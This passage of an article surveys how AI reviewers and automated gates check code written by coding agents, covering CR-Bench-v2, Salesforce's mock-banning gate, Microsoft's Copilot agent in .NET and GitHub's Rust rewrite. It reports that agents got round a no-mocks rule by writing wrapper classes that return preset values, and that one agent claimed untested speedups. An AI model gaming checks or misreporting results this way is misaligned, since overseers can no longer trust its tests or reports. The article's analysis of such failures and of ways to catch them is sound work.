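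*CR-Bench-v2* gives credit for finding bugs that every human reviewer missed, unlike *SWE-PRBench* (2026), the benchmark that Qiu and Gill used. All the changes in *CR-Bench-v2* were merged with the bug apparently still in them.

The best agents, running GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of the known bugs, including almost half of the severe ones and just over a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, or about 14.

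Pereira and colleagues also had three AI judges decide whether each comment was useful, even if it concerned something other than the known bug. Gemini Code Assist scored 78% on this measure, although it missed nearly all the known bugs. A company that asked its engineers only whether the comments were worth reading could easily overrate such a reviewer.

The remaining 22% probably underestimates how many comments were wrong or unhelpful. The judges were told to label a comment as noise "only" if it was really annoying or unhelpful, and otherwise to call it valid. Three developers also labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments, and one of the AI judges agreed with their majority verdict 71.7% of the time. The developers often disagreed with one another too.

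*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Microsoft study in which only 15% of human reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect.

For all four models, asking an agent to look again for bugs it had missed raised both its detection rate and the share of its comments that were useful. This seems to contradict Song's experiment, where a second round mostly added false alarms. But the agents that looked twice also had stricter instructions to report only bugs they were confident about in their first review, which may have caused the improvement in usefulness.

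The detection rate of one third may understate or overstate how well the agents find bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 selected the bugs from the bug reports and fixes without seeing the original changes, so nobody established that a careful reader could have spotted each bug at the time. The change that last touched a faulty line may also have only moved it. The rate may be too high because the code is public and the models may have seen the fixes during training. The models are also about a year old, and none of the agents could run the code, except possibly Gemini Code Assist, whose workings are secret, whereas Codex could run it at Datadog.

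Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide what gets merged. The low detection rate is a good reason not to replace human reviewers. But if people keep reviewing every change as carefully as before, fewer faulty changes will pass when an AI reviewer can also block them. The benchmark can't measure how many sound changes the AI reviewer would block, because every change in the benchmark has a known bug.

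### Salesforce's gate against mocks

Coding agents used by a Salesforce team that builds a product called Agent Fabric kept writing tests with mocks, a problem that suited a fixed rule. Mocks are stand-ins that return preset answers in place of a real part of the program. For example, a test of the login rate limiter could replace the stored count of wrong passwords with a mock that always returns 5. The test would confirm that the server refuses the next attempt, but it would pass even if the real program never saved the count.

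Sharma and Garrote explain in *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed* that telling the agents not to use mocks worked only some of the time. The team then added a gate that inspects every proposed change and fails the build if it finds a forbidden pattern, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction in its prompt.

The agents also found ways around such rules. If the team banned mocks, an agent might write a thin wrapper that did the same thing under another name. For the rate limiter, it could look like this:

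```python
class LoginCounter:
    def wrong_attempts(self, account):
        return 5
```

A gate that searches for the word "mock" would accept this class. Mutation testing could expose it, because every test would still pass after a tool broke the real counter. Sharma and Garrote call mutation testing one of the most useful signals in their pipeline and say it led them to real defects. They also recommend end-to-end tests, which run the whole system.

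The article doesn't specify the order in which the checks run, or whether a poor result in mutation testing blocks a merge. It also gives no figures for defects, false alarms or delay. It makes a good case that a gate enforces a simple rule more reliably than a prompt does, but not that the team's software became more reliable as a result. People still review the changes, and review was the first stage to come under strain when the agents began producing code faster.

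### Ten months of agent changes at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) gives much more detailed figures. It covers 878 changes by GitHub's Copilot coding agent to the .NET runtime, the core software that runs programs written in languages such as C#. The changes date from between May 2025 and March 2026. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has an interest in the agent's success, but the account reports failures openly.

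The process works roughly like this:

1. A maintainer of the project gives the agent a task.
2. The agent writes the code and tests on a Linux machine.
3. An automatic service builds and tests the change in dozens of configurations, and an AI reviewer comments on it.
4. People review the change. The agent revises it, or a person edits the code directly.
5. A person decides whether to merge it.

The AI reviewer only gives feedback, but the team won't merge a change meant to improve performance without measurements. The agent had claimed improvements such as a twofold speedup without testing them. It can now have a separate program run benchmarks on dedicated machines. In one case the results were disappointing, and the agent found that its approach was flawed.

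At first the agent could not build the project because a firewall blocked the packages it needed. Of its changes from that period, 38% were eventually merged, compared with 69% after the team began fixing the setup. The models also improved over the same months, so the setup may not explain the whole difference. Still, when an agent can't run the quality gates itself, someone else has to find the mistakes they would have caught.

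| | Coding agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 878 | 4,493 |
| Share merged, of those decided | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| Median comments on a merged change | 10 | 7 |
| Merged changes to which someone else added code | 52.3% | 10.3% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because people gave the agent simpler tasks and kept the hardest work for themselves. The agent's changes still needed a lot of human attention. Only about 30% of the merged ones needed no further commits after people began reviewing them.

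Microsoft later reverted 3 of the 535 agent changes it had merged (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). At the second rate, it would have reverted about four of the agent's changes, only one more than it did. More than half of the agent's changes date from the last three months, so problems had less time to appear. The other changes often involved AI as well. The low revert rates suggest that obvious disasters were rare, but they are weak evidence about subtler faults, because a revert count misses any fault that nobody has noticed or that someone repaired with a new change.

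They also can't show what the AI reviewer contributed, because it comments on every change and there is no group of changes without its comments to compare against. A company might instead count how often authors act on the comments, but that measure means less when the author is an agent, because agents may also act on mistaken complaints. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes how its reviewer groups repeated comments and lets developers apply suggested fixes in batches, which makes the comments easier to act on whether or not they are right.

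The agent also produced changes faster than people could review them. On a flight in January 2026, one engineer used his phone to start nine changes. Microsoft estimates that each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of review, or at least 4.5 to 9 hours in total. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers had not yet reviewed them.

### Rewriting Copilot's runtime one part at a time

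Stephen Toub, the engineer on that flight, also led a much larger project, GitHub's 2026 rewrite of the runtime of its Copilot agent. The runtime manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models. Coding agents translated it from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

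Each of the team's proposed changes moved one component to Rust and went straight into the main version of the code, as Engineer's Codex (2026) explains in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. Bun, by contrast, replaced everything at once. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the move. An interface called N-API let the remaining TypeScript code work with the new Rust parts.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 changes, with automated testing and human review as the main checks. Working in parts makes a failed release easier to diagnose than one large merge, because the team has fewer recent changes to search. The team can also find a problem before the agents repeat it in other components. But this makes users part of the testing, and a rare fault may still go unnoticed through many releases.

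Toub estimated that the work took about $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of his time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates also built connections to other software and reviewed the work, so the full cost was higher. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was three to six times as fast when it ran as a separate program. None of these figures shows how many faults the tests or reviewers caught.

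Jovanović notes that no person read all 800,000 lines. Toub would have had to read about 6,700 lines an hour to do it alone in three 40-hour weeks. As with Bun, the team could compare the new program with the old one, which reduces the need to read every line but doesn't remove it. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss hidden behaviour in the old system.

### Faults that got through

The best evidence on what these gates miss would be a detailed public postmortem of an AI-written change that passed every gate and then caused a production failure. Neither the Datadog story nor the Salesforce article includes one, and OpenAI doesn't say whether AI wrote any of the changes in Datadog's replay. The hot-reload fault in Bun comes close. It passed the tests and reviewers, then broke a feature for some users, but it affected a developer tool rather than a live service.

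Microsoft describes a milder case involving a bug in .NET's decoder for Base64, a way of writing any data as plain text. The decoder sometimes wrongly reported that there was too little memory for text containing spaces. Spaces don't count in Base64, so `TWFu` and `TW Fu` both decode to "Man" and need the same amount of memory.

The agent found the missing condition and added it with some tests. Reviewers asked for more tests, the agent wrote them, and the team merged the change. The fix was correct but covered only the reported case, and the developer who had reported the bug had to reopen the issue after later realising that the same problem occurred in other variations.

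A better gate would generate many texts, insert spaces at random and check that each still decodes to exactly the same result, even when the memory is barely large enough. This would probably have found the other variations without anyone having to think of them, whereas more tests of that one case would not have. A reviewer could also have asked where else the decoder relied on the same assumption.

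### Whether people should still read the code

Many teams have already stopped reviewing some of the code their agents write. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on public GitHub projects, examined 268 merged agent changes from July and August 2026, excluding small personal projects. It found that 54.5% had no human reviewer on record, although some owners may have read the code without leaving a review.

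*Harness Engineering* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's own account, describes an experiment in which three engineers, later seven, produced a working product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The engineers specified what they wanted and built the environment and feedback that the agents needed. They made about 3.5 changes per engineer per day, and the team estimated that the work took a tenth of the usual time.

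Supporters of this approach can also point out that human review misses many problems. People had approved the changes behind Datadog's incidents, and the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* stayed in the code until someone reported them. Sharma and Garrote observe that reading a large finished change is harder than following a colleague's work over several days. Reviewers may therefore catch even less in code from agents.

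But these examples include only the faults that people missed, because faults that a reviewer catches never become incidents, so they don't show that reading code is useless. The AI reviewers also missed most of the same faults, so they are not yet a good replacement. AAIF reports that the company HumanLayer similarly argues that software can't be produced without people until agents have much better ways to verify it.

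In one of Microsoft's examples, someone had suggested that .NET should reject certain odd search patterns, such as `^*`, which it had always accepted. The agent made the change neatly and updated the tests to match, so a gate that only ran the tests would have passed it. But a person who read the altered tests realised that the old ones recorded a deliberate decision to accept these patterns, and he closed both the change and the original request.

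Reading code also helps people repair it later. A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older relatives, runs a ten-stage AI review and merged 2,822 of 3,478 proposed changes in ten months. Its principal engineer, Austin Brown, says engineers can now finish in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the result well enough to fix it in the middle of the night. He calls this "comprehension debt". The problem could remain even if the AI reviewers caught every fault they looked for. AAIF gives no repair times that would show how serious it is.

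Microsoft wants AI to do more of the routine checking so that people can concentrate on design and system-wide effects. This seems more realistic than asking people to read every line, and safer than skipping human review. If time is short, changes to existing tests deserve a person's attention early, as the search-pattern example shows, and so do changes that no test covers.
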